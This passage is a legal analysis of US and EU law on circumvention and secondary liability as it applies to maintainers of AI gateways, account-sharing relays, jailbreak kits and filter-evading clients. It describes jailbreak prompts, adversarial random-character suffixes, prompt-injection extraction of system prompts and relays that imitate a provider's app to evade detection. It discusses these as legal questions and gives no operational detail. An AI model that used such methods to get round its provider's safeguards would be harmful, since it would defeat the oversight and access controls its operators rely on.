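The basic ban, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, applies to anyone who circumvents a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily have to supply information, or apply a process or treatment, to reach the work, and the copyright owner has authorised this requirement. A password page in front of a library of e-books meets the definition. The measure does not have to be strong. In the DVD litigation that became *Universal v. Corley*, the trial court rejected the argument that a cipher was too weak to count.

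Two more bans cover tools. Section 1201(a)(2) concerns tools for getting past access controls, such as the login page of a streaming service. Section 1201(b) concerns tools for getting past measures that protect one of the copyright owner's rights. For example, a feature that stops subscribers from saving a film protects the right to copy it.

According to *Copyright Law of the United States*, the tool bans apply to anyone who manufactures, imports, offers to the public, provides or otherwise traffics in a forbidden "technology, product, service, device, component, or part". Putting a program in a public repository offers it to the public. Giving it away is no defence, and the judge in a recent Google case, discussed below, rejected the argument that a supplier has to sell the technology.

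A tool is forbidden if it meets any one of three tests, the first two of which *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2001) quotes in full:

- Somebody designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has only a limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier and with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for circumvention.

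Meeting any one of the tests is enough for liability, so a tool's lawful uses do not always protect its maintainer. For example, a maintainer could write an ordinary program and still be liable under the marketing test for advertising it as a way around a company's access controls. The second test, which concerns commercially significant uses, is hard to apply to free software because a program can be very useful without earning anyone money.

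However, all three tests depend on the statute's definition of circumvention. A program whose only purpose is to break a provider's rules may still be lawful under section 1201 if the provider enforces those rules with something other than an access control on a copyrighted work.

The statute also contains permanent exceptions. The most relevant to maintainers, section 1201(f), lets people develop and share a means of circumvention so that an independently written program can work with another program, as long as this is necessary and infringes no copyright. The developer of an alternative client for a coding service could try to rely on it. It would help much less with a feature for dividing one subscription among paying strangers, because it allows sharing the tool only to make programs work together.

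### Which work does the safeguard protect?

A provider could point to several things as the copyrighted work its login page protects, but each has problems. The most valuable is the model, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes that nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright covers generative models. An automated training process sets a model's weights, so it is hard to identify a human author. Even if copyright covers the model, users of a hosted service may never gain access to it, because other programs pass their prompts in and the answers out.

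Copyright probably protects some of those other programs, which run the user interface, filter text and count usage. But a person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets an answer, not the filter's code, and the answer is unlikely to be the provider's copyrighted work. American copyright law requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Providers may also have given away any rights they had in the output. The publisher Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI's terms purport to transfer ownership of output to its customers, as Judge Stein (2025) describes in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

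The claim is stronger for two kinds of text. One is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before every conversation. Copyright may protect it if a person wrote it and it is long enough to be original. The other is someone else's work that the model might reproduce, such as a song lyric. A filter that blocks lyrics keeps the user from reaching a copyrighted work, but the provider would have to show that it runs the filter with the songwriter's authority.

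### Printers, garage doors and a computer game

The second question is whether the safeguard controls access to the work the provider names. Three appeals courts developed most of the law on this question in disputes unrelated to publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes a line of cases in which makers of durable goods sued under section 1201 for purposes some consider anti-competitive.

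Lexmark, a printer maker, put chips in its toner cartridges, and its printers refused any cartridge that failed an electronic handshake. Static Control sold chips that let rival cartridges pass. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit threw out an injunction Lexmark had won. The court reasoned that the handshake controlled whether the printer's control program would run, but not access to the program, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program straight from its memory. The court compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front.

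This reasoning helps anyone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model, since they already have a complete copy of the model. It helps users of a hosted model less, because the provider doesn't offer unrestricted access to it.

*Chamberlain v. Skylink*, decided in 2004, concerned a universal remote control that could open Chamberlain's garage doors. Homeowners had bought the openers and were entitled to use the software inside them. The Federal Circuit held that section 1201 forbids only access that has a reasonable relationship to a right that copyright protects. Chamberlain lost because homeowners did not infringe any copyright by opening their own garages.

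In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about the game-playing program Glider, the Ninth Circuit refused to require a link between circumvention and copyright infringement. Blizzard used a program called Warden to look for bots when players logged in and at intervals during play. The court found that Warden controlled access to the experience of moving through the game's world, which depended on Blizzard's servers, but not to the game's code or its stored images and sounds, which players already had on their own computers. MDY was therefore liable for trafficking even though players who used Glider did not infringe copyright by breaking the rule against bots.

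*MDY* is the best precedent for a provider. A provider's account checks work much as Warden did, and a conversation with a chatbot, like the game world in *MDY*, comes into being only while the server runs. Unlike a chatbot conversation, though, the game world was clearly a copyrighted work, because Blizzard's artists had created it. *MDY* also shows that a program can come under the ban through its updates. MDY released Glider before Blizzard introduced Warden, then rewrote it to escape detection and charged extra for a version with more protection against being caught.

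The outcome could depend on which court hears the case. A student who reaches a coding assistant through a relay usually infringes nobody's copyright. The lack of infringement would defeat the provider's claim under *Chamberlain* but not under *MDY*, a Ninth Circuit decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in that circuit. Microsoft sued in Virginia, where the federal appeals court does not appear to have chosen between the two rulings.

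### The Copyright Office on jailbreaks and new accounts

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on the act of circumvention. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative models. Academics and a security-policy group, the HPC, wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including tests of whether a model can be made to produce harmful text.

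The Register recommended refusing the exemption. She thought the research was valuable and probably non-infringing, but concluded that section 1201 was not preventing it. Researchers feared losing their accounts, and a copyright exemption would not stop a company from closing them. She also thought the researchers' work was unlikely to involve circumvention. She considered three kinds of safeguard.

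The U.S. Copyright Office called account systems that check a user's credentials a prime example of an access control. Breaking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described using valid credentials, either by opening a new account with another credit card and phone number after a ban or by borrowing a colleague's account. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention, because the access control has worked as designed. One researcher whom Midjourney had banned opened two more accounts and finished the project. The Register found no evidence that the company had threatened a section 1201 claim over this.

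Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given time, did not seem to the Register of Copyrights to control access at all. They require users to hold back from doing something, whereas the statute describes a measure that requires users to supply something. Some researchers avoided the limits by switching internet addresses. The Register cited a 2016 court decision that a website did not effectively control access when it blocked traffic from certain cloud companies but stayed open through others.

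Her view of filters and refusals matters most for jailbreak kits. She found that external filters, hidden safety instructions and a model's training to refuse do not require users to apply any information or process to gain access, since a "near infinite variety of prompts" passes through. She added that the service appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other. The prompt may frustrate the safeguard's purpose, but it doesn't technically remove or impair the safeguard. The closest example of ordinary circumvention in the evidence was adding strings of seemingly random characters to a prompt, and she doubted that even this qualified.

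A good deal of case law supports the Register's reasoning on accounts, although some courts have disagreed. In *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), for example, a federal judge in California accepted that unauthorised use of a password could be circumvention. The Register's reasoning on filters is weaker, because a measure that lets almost everyone in can still control access by keeping a few people out. The researchers had mostly described getting past filters with clever wording, so the Register had no reason to decide whether using a program to switch a filter off would be circumvention.

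The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. NTIA argued that a prompt circumvents an access control if it extracts a system prompt that the model was trained not to reveal. It supported the exemption and believed researchers who said that fear of section 1201 discouraged their work. The Justice Department's computer-crime section had also written in support of protecting good-faith AI research. The Register replied that nobody had identified a specific project that section 1201 had stopped. She also worried that an unnecessary exemption would imply that similar conduct outside it was illegal, when it probably was not.

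Maintainers can cite this analysis, but it does not bind courts, and the Register based it on what she repeatedly called a thin record. Winning the exemption would not have protected toolmakers, because the statute makes a rulemaking exemption a defence only to claims under the basic ban on circumvention. A researcher with an exemption could get past a lock, but somebody who published a program to help other researchers do so could still be liable for trafficking.

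Exemptions last three years, so the next set is due in October 2027. The last round opened in June 2023, with petitions due that summer. The same timetable would have put the new round's petition stage in mid-2026. The Register noted that unsuccessful petitioners could return with more evidence.

### What the courts have decided

Courts have come closest to ruling on jailbreaks in a set of lawsuits by OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical questions. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleges that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida to gain access, then used dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, inputs written to make the model reveal how it worked. The alleged conduct resembles the situation on which the Register and NTIA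 disagreed. Pathway moved to dismiss the case, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that OpenEvidence had not stated a circumvention claim.

OpenEvidence brought two more suits that June. One, brought under the DMCA and other laws, accused Doximity, which runs a network for doctors, of having engineers pose as physicians to extract OpenEvidence's code, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. The other accused Veracity Health of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to obtain information.

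All three suits ended without any known ruling on whether prompt injection is circumvention. OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Veracity settled with OpenEvidence soon afterwards (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

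Judges have ruled on circumvention claims over automated copying from websites, many of them brought against AI companies and their suppliers. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler ignored the robots.txt files on its sites, which tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Judge Stein dismissed the circumvention claim in December 2025. He wrote that a robots.txt file no more controls access than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, and that ignoring a request is not circumvention. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, calls it the first such decision in AI copyright litigation. An AI provider's terms of service likewise state restrictions without controlling access. If a country restriction exists only in those terms, the provider has no section 1201 claim against the maintainer of a tool that ignores it.

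Google's SearchGuard sends a small test to an unfamiliar visitor's browser and blocks most automated programs. A person's browser passes the test without the person noticing. SerpApi sells search results that it collects by getting past the test. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 for circumvention and for supplying a service whose purpose was circumvention.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi in July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that she dismissed the claims for good for the many results pages that contain nothing copyrighted. Other pages show licensed pictures, but Google had not alleged facts showing that the pictures' owners had authorised it to protect them with SearchGuard, so she let it try again on that point. She also found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention by claiming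 that SerpApi disguised its programs as human visitors and shared a solved test with browsers that had never taken it.

Google revived its claims in August with an argument about Reddit, the discussion site whose posts it licenses. PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* describes an allegation that Reddit had specifically asked Google to use technical measures against scrapers. SerpApi (2026) replied that Google had still not plausibly alleged authorisation from any copyright owner. The judge dismissed the new complaint in November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's practices were lawful, and that she gave Google until 30 November to amend again or have the case end permanently.

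Reddit did better in New York, where it sued SerpApi and one of SerpApi's customers, the AI search company Perplexity, over the same SearchGuard tests. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let Reddit's claims over circumvention and access tools go ahead. The defendants argued that a measure can't control access to pages that any human may read. The judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens for residents of a house but not for other visitors. Reddit had also described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorised access, a detail missing from Google's first complaint.

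The New York court did not choose between *Chamberlain* and *MDY*, because it thought Reddit had shown a link to infringement anyway. It dismissed the separate claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard controls access but not what people do with the posts afterwards.

Both judges ruled before trial on what the plaintiffs had alleged, but the two cases show that a company can plausibly describe disguised automated traffic as circumvention. That increases the legal risk for maintainers of some relays. The Register's view that switching addresses is harmless came from a case in which other routes to the website stayed open, and the judge in the Reddit case was not persuaded by a similar argument. Google lost because it was protecting other people's works or no works at all. An AI provider that points to its own software could easily prove its own authority, but it would still have to explain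 how the tool gives anyone access to that software.

### The four kinds of tool

A plain gateway is safe in nearly all cases. Its users supply keys they are entitled to use, so it circumvents nothing. It also has commercially significant purposes, such as central billing and caching answers. A maintainer would have to do something unusual to bring it under the ban, such as adding a feature that breaks into other people's accounts.

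An account-sharing relay also uses valid credentials, and the Register, NTIA and most district courts would see no circumvention in that alone. The risk comes from features that hide the relay. If a provider's servers check whether a request comes from the provider's own app, and a relay imitates the app to pass, the maintainer has written something much like SerpApi's service or the later versions of Glider. If those features are central to the relay, the maintainer may fail the primary-purpose test, and a project page that promises users won't be detected is useful evidence under the marketing test. The provider still has to identify a copyrighted work that the check protects. I expect the parties to argue mainly about that requirement, and the provider could well lose.

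A jailbreak kit meets the primary-purpose test in the ordinary sense of the words, since people write jailbreaks to defeat safeguards. But on the Register's reasoning, the prompts do not circumvent anything. A text file of prompts also may not count as a "technology" or a "product", though a program that generates and tests prompts fits those words more easily. A kit that extracts system prompts is at greatest risk, because NTIA's argument applies to it and the system prompts may be copyrighted.

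A filter-evading client can come closer to circumvention than a jailbreak kit does if it interferes with the filter's operation rather than merely rewording the request. "Deactivate" and "impair" naturally describe a program that stops a filter from running. But the user typically gets a new image or passage of text that nobody owned beforehand. A filter against sexual pictures of real people protects those people, which has very little to do with copyright law.

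In Microsoft's suit over its Azure image service, the stolen keys make the hacking claim easy but weaken the anti-circumvention claim. A stolen key is still a valid credential, and a judge who followed the majority of district courts would say that using one is not circumvention. Microsoft has a better argument about the client, which tried to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts, but it would have to identify the copyrighted work that the client gave access to. If that work is the image model, the copyright owner would presumably be OpenAI, and Microsoft would need to show that it controls access to the model with OpenAI's authority. That may be easy for a business partner to prove, but Google's experience suggests that a court will want the details.

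The claim against Ricky Yuen has a further difficulty because his alleged version of the relay was for Google's cloud. Microsoft has to connect that code to locks on its own service or to an injury of its own. Anyone injured by a violation may sue under section 1201, and the judges in both SerpApi cases read that right to extend beyond copyright owners. No court appears to have ruled on Microsoft's section 1201 counts against Yuen or any other defendant.

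### What a violation costs

A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. The judge sets the amount, from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or performance of a service.

Suppose a court decides that a free program violates the trafficking ban, and people have downloaded 1,000 copies. If each copy counts as one product, the maintainer owes $200 to $2,500 per copy, or $200,000 to $2.5 million in total. If the court treats the repository as a single offer to the public, the maintainer owes $200 to $2,500 in total. Judges have counted physical goods by the item. In *Sony v. Filipiak* (2005), a California court awarded damages for each device that a seller of PlayStation modification chips had sold. Downloads are harder to count fairly, because automated systems fetch many copies that no person ever runs,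 and other people may distribute forks without the maintainer's involvement.

A court can reduce the damages, even to nothing, for a person who did not know and had no reason to believe that they were violating the section. A maintainer who relied on the Register's analysis of jailbreak prompts would have a reasonable claim to this relief. The claim would be weaker if the maintainer had received a letter from a provider setting out its case. For a repeat violation within three years of a judgment, the court can triple the award, which would raise the maximum for 1,000 copies to $7.5 million.

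Relay operators may face larger total damages than maintainers, because each request through a relay might count as a separate act. Google asked for damages per act from SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff and reported revenue of a few million dollars a year. At $200 per act, 50,000 acts would come to $10 million.

### European law

The European Union has two sets of rules, both somewhat more favourable to toolmakers. For most works, the 2001 Copyright Directive bans tools under three tests very similar to the American ones, but it protects only measures meant to prevent acts the copyright owner has not authorised. The EU's Court of Justice took an approach closer to *Chamberlain* than to *MDY* in *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), a dispute over devices that let consoles run other companies' software. It told national courts to consider whether a less restrictive measure would have given enough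 protection, and what people actually used the devices for.

For locks on computer programs, the Software Directive applies instead. It covers the circulation of any means whose "sole intended purpose" is to help people remove or get round the lock without authorisation. A relay that also manages a company's own keys has another purpose, so its maintainer has a defence that the American tests might not provide. The Court of Justice narrowed software copyright further in *Sony v. Datel* (2024). Datel's program changed how PlayStation games behaved by altering values they stored in memory while they ran, without changing their code. The court held that copyright in a computer program does not extend to such values. The maintainer of a client that changes a hosted model's output without copying any of the provider's code could make a similar argument.

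## When does a toolmaker answer for what users do?

Except under the trafficking bans, a provider or victim who sues over published code usually has to show that a user did something wrong and that the maintainer shares the blame. American courts worked out much of the law on shared blame in copyright cases about machines and services that people used to copy films and music. The latest, *Cox v. Sony Music* (2026), is a Supreme Court decision that made such claims much harder to win.

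### The video recorder and the file-sharing programs

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because its buyers taped television programmes without permission. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law under which the seller of an ordinary article is not liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe. The product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use. Some copyright owners also had no objection to the taping (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The children's television host Mr. Rogers testified that he was glad parents could record his show and watch it with their children.

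In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away programs for copying files directly between users' computers. A study for the plaintiffs found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted, according to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw). The defendants had no central server and could not see what people copied. The Ninth Circuit held that *Sony* protected them because the programs also had lawful uses.

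The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It read *Sony* as barring courts from presuming bad intent from a product's design and sale alone, but not from considering other evidence of intent. Anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the device has lawful uses. The Court sent the case back and strongly hinted at how the lower court should rule.

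The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that record companies were suing. Neither tried to develop a filter for copyrighted files. Both earned their money from advertisements, so their income rose with use, which was mostly infringing. The Court said that neither the missing filter nor the advertising income would be enough without other evidence.

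Smaller facts in the opinion are closer to the everyday work of a software project. When users wrote to ask about playing copyrighted films they had downloaded, the companies helped them. StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring infringement. Some of StreamCast's most damaging advertisements were only proposals, but the Court still counted them as evidence of what the company was trying to do.

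### *Cox v. Sony Music*

Cox Communications sells internet access. Over two years, music companies sent it 163,148 notices that its subscribers were sharing copyrighted files, according to Caselaw Logger's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and could end in disconnection. Ochoa writes that it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement, because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

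On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas wrote for seven that a service provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, and its warnings to subscribers, though weak, counted in its favour.

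For more than fifty years, lower courts had also held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, but the majority's decision ruled out liability on that basis. Under the earlier rule, a maintainer who learned that a particular user was infringing and kept helping them would have had good reason to worry.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), she thought earlier cases had left open other theories, such as aiding and abetting, and that the majority had closed them off without properly explaining why. Cox would still win under her approach because it did not know who was infringing. A notice identified a connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with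 the Wi-Fi password might have been using. But she would sometimes infer intent if a defendant was nearly certain what a particular person was going to do.

Ochoa prefers her approach and criticises the majority for treating services like products. Sony had no further contact with a video recorder after selling it, whereas Cox could have disconnected a customer at any time. A maintainer is mostly in Sony's position, since nobody can recall a downloaded program. But a maintainer who answers questions and issues updates has continuing contact with some users.

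*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, the rule that makes a person liable for infringement they profit from directly and have the right and ability to stop. The Fourth Circuit had already held that Cox was not vicariously liable, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A maintainer who only publishes code rarely has the control this rule requires. If customers infringe copyright, a relay operator who charges them by the token and can close their accounts may well meet both requirements.

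### Rulings since *Cox*

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors accuse NVIDIA of supplying customers with scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) replied that the scripts were part of a general-purpose platform for building AI models, which had many legitimate uses. In May 2026 the judge allowed the claim to continue. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the judge considered the scripts rather than the whole platform, and the authors had alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. The judge also held that distributing code for the purpose of infringement can be inducement even without advertising.

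A project's general usefulness may not protect its maintainer from liability, because a court can examine one component of a gateway separately even if the gateway has many lawful uses.

A month later the Supreme Court gave defendants some help in *Hikma v. Amarin*, a patent case about the label and marketing of a generic drug. The appeals court had combined the label with other statements and asked whether doctors could read them as instructions to infringe. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) reports that the justices unanimously rejected this approach. Encouragement can be implicit, but it must be "clear" to the relevant audience and "affirmative", and speculation about how people may understand a vague statement is not enough. Mayer Brown expects the reasoning to apply in copyright cases too.

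The liability of a defendant who ignores specific complaints is less clear. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer alleged that the platform had done nothing about more than 100 takedown notices, and a California court let his claims proceed. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) says the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Twitter stored the photographs on its own service, though, and a maintainer does not normally store what users make. Both *Grecco* and *Nazemian* are early rulings in which the courts assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

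### Most misuse of AI infringes no copyright

*Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* all depend on a user infringing copyright, but most people who misuse an AI model do not infringe it. A thief who runs up a bill on a stolen API key does not copy anyone's work. A fake nude picture wrongs the person it depicts, whoever owns the original photograph. An AI provider cannot rely on *Grokster* alone to claim damages in these cases.

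The *Sony* rule protects products with substantial noninfringing uses, and a use can violate a provider's terms without infringing copyright. A relay that exists only to share subscriptions in breach of those terms is therefore not "tailored to infringement", even if the provider approves of none of its uses.

Some users of AI models infringe copyright. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing the image-generation company Midjourney for copyright infringement. In August 2026 they argued that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If a maintainer published a client for getting famous cartoon characters past an image filter and advertised it for that purpose, *Grokster* would apply quite directly. The natural plaintiff would be the film studio that owns the characters,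 rather than the AI provider.

### Aiding and abetting

Victims of other wrongs have to rely on the general law of aiding and abetting, under which a person who knowingly and substantially helps someone commit a wrong can share liability for it. Two recent Supreme Court decisions show what counts as knowing and substantial help.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had helped the group by letting it use their platforms. The US Supreme Court ruled for the companies. It required "a conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2023). The help need not go directly into the wrongful act, but the defendant must have taken a culpable part in that act. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech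 Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that assisting a criminal enterprise in general is not enough.

Courts judge the help by six flexible factors, which the Federalist Society lists as the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. If a stranger downloads a maintainer's relay and fills it with stolen keys, the amount of help may be large, since the thief's whole business runs on the program. But the maintainer was not present, has no relation with the thief, and may never learn that the thief exists.

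*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the maintainer's position because it concerned manufacturers. Mexico sued seven American gun makers for aiding illegal sales that supplied drug cartels. Its basic theory was that the companies had not taken reasonable care to stop the trafficking (summary in U.S. Supreme Court, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025). The Court unanimously rejected it. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to police (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson faulted Mexico for not identifying which dealers had broken the law or which laws they had broken (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit*).

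A provider that sues over a relay would face the same difficulty. A relay's maintainer can read reports that hackers use such programs, but that is much like knowing that some dealers sell guns to cartels. The situation changes if a thief tells the maintainer that a batch of stolen keys has stopped working, and the maintainer provides a fix. The maintainer then knows of a particular wrong and has acted to help it succeed.

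These decisions may not protect maintainers everywhere. One interpreted a terrorism statute and the other an exception to gun makers' immunity. A woman suing over a fake nude would probably rely on state law, and state courts can set their own standard. Providers may have trouble suing someone for helping users break a federal statute that doesn't mention helpers. The majority in *Cox* remarked that Congress ordinarily says so expressly when it wants helpers to be liable, which gives courts a reason to reject the claim.

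### Reading intent from a public project

Whichever theory a claimant chooses, much of the argument will be about what the maintainer intended. In *Grokster*, the film companies needed court-ordered disclosure to obtain internal emails. An open-source project does much of its work in public, and its version history usually preserves old wording and code with dates and account names. If a maintainer deletes an embarrassing sentence after receiving a lawyer's letter, that history often records the deletion too.

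Evidence of a maintainer's intent has to concern the specific wrong alleged. Proof that a maintainer wanted people to evade a country restriction is not proof that the maintainer wanted them to use stolen keys, and neither proves an intention to help anyone make abusive images. The evidence also has to come from the maintainer's own words or conduct. A stranger's boast in a discussion thread reveals little about the maintainer's intent unless the maintainer repeats it or builds on it.

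A project's description is the closest thing it has to an advertisement. "One address for all your company's models" describes a gateway, and a statement that the program works with Claude describes compatibility. In *Hikma*, the justices treated the phrase "generic Vascepa", which named a rival's drug, as normal industry practice. "Resell subscriptions without getting banned", however, is good evidence that the maintainer wants users to break the provider's terms, though it doesn't show where the subscriptions come from. A notice that the program is "for educational use only" may help a little if the rest of the project is consistent with it. Grokster also warned some users, but the warnings didn't help its defense because it never blocked anyone and had promoted the infringing use itself.

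Instructions can show a toolmaker's intent better than slogans because they describe an actual use. The *Grokster* Court gave teaching people how to infringe as an example of an active step to encourage infringement. A page on how to collect and use API keys that other people leaked by accident is addressed to thieves, while a page that only explains where to enter a key proves nothing, since paying customers enter keys in the same place.

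Under the *Nazemian* approach, a court looks at each feature separately and asks what else it is for. Separate billing has many lawful uses. A component that searches public websites for exposed keys could belong to a security project that warns the owners, but that explanation no longer fits if the component passes the keys straight to a relay. Missing features are weaker evidence. After *Grokster* and *Cox*, a court cannot find a maintainer liable merely for failing to build an abuse filter, although it may give the omission some weight alongside clearer proof.

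A maintainer's replies to users may be the most dangerous evidence, because they can show both that the maintainer knew about the misuse and that they helped with it. Fixing a crash for an anonymous user only helps somebody run a program, but the same fix looks like participation if the user has just said that the accounts belong to other people. Not replying is much safer under *Cox*, and refusing to help is useful evidence for the defence. Maintainers of busy projects will miss many messages, so a claimant should have to show that the maintainer read the relevant one.

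If a maintainer changes a tool after a provider blocks it, the change shows that the maintainer knew the tool had stopped working, and perhaps that the provider had blocked it on purpose. What the change does matters more than how quickly it was made. Providers revise their interfaces for ordinary reasons, and every compatible program then needs an update. An update that adopts a newly documented format proves very little. If the update disguises the program as the provider's own app, and the maintainer's note says this is to avoid detection, it is strong evidence that the maintainer meant to defeat the block. Even then, the maintainer may only want to let paying subscribers use a client they prefer.

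Sponsorship is evidence of motive. In *Grokster*, advertising revenue mattered because it grew with infringing use, but it was not enough without other evidence. A fixed monthly payment for displaying a logo does not rise with misuse of the software. A commission on each customer referred to a relay seller is more like Grokster's advertising revenue because it rises with the seller's trade. The wording of the sponsor's notice also matters because a maintainer who publishes an offer of cut-price access is promoting that offer, whoever wrote it. A feature built at the sponsor's request would be worse for the maintainer because it would connect the payment to the tool's design.

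A very low price may suggest that a sponsor's accounts are stolen, but suspicion alone does not count as knowledge. Patent law treats "willful blindness" as knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability of wrongdoing and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Under that rule, a maintainer who privately wrote "don't tell me where the keys come from" would risk being treated as having known, while one who never thought to ask would not. Negligence is a separate question.

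Courts will consider this evidence together, as the Supreme Court did in *Grokster*, but *Hikma* limits what a claimant can prove by combining weak evidence. A missing filter, a dubious sponsor and an ambiguous slogan do not together amount to clear encouragement, though they carry much more weight alongside one plain statement of encouragement or one knowing act of help.

### A gateway that thieves also use

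The maintainer of a plain gateway has a strong defence, since the program has ordinary business uses and works the same way for everyone. The maintainer knows that some people load stolen keys, as Sony knew that some people would copy films to keep, but has not invited them to and cannot tell who they are. The maintainer can rely on *Cox* against the copyright claim, and on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* against most of the others. OneAPI's popularity with resellers therefore does not prove that its maintainers meant to serve them.

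The maintainer should still be ready to prove that the tool has lawful uses. In *Grokster*, Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues complained that the defendants had offered little evidence of lawful use beyond anecdotes. The names of companies that run the gateway and bug reports from their engineers would be better evidence than a list of possible uses. The defence can fail for one component, as it did for NVIDIA, or for one user whom the maintainer knowingly helps.

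### A relay sponsored by relay sellers

An account-sharing relay is harder to defend because its main function often breaks the provider's terms. Most of the sub2api project's listed sponsors sold relay access. No court is known to have ruled on the project or its maintainer, and the sponsor list alone would not settle a case.

The best defence for a maintainer in this position is that sponsors pay to reach the project's audience, so the payment is better evidence of their purposes than of the maintainer's. Everyone gets the same program free, including the sponsors, their competitors, and people who share one subscription at home. Selling pooled access may also be only a breach of contract, and the maintainer can say that displaying a seller's logo is not participation in theft.

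The defence is good against a claim that the maintainer aided the theft of keys. It is weaker against a claim for interfering with the provider's contracts, because the breach of terms is itself the harm. It would largely fail if the maintainer kept a sponsor's advertisement up and went on fixing the sponsor's problems after a provider had shown the maintainer that the sponsor was selling stolen accounts.

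An auditing feature such as sub2api's lets an operator look for abuse, which Grokster never offered, but it also lets the operator read customers' prompts. A court would therefore want to know how the maintainer described the feature and what operators used it for.

### Jailbreak kits and filter-evading clients

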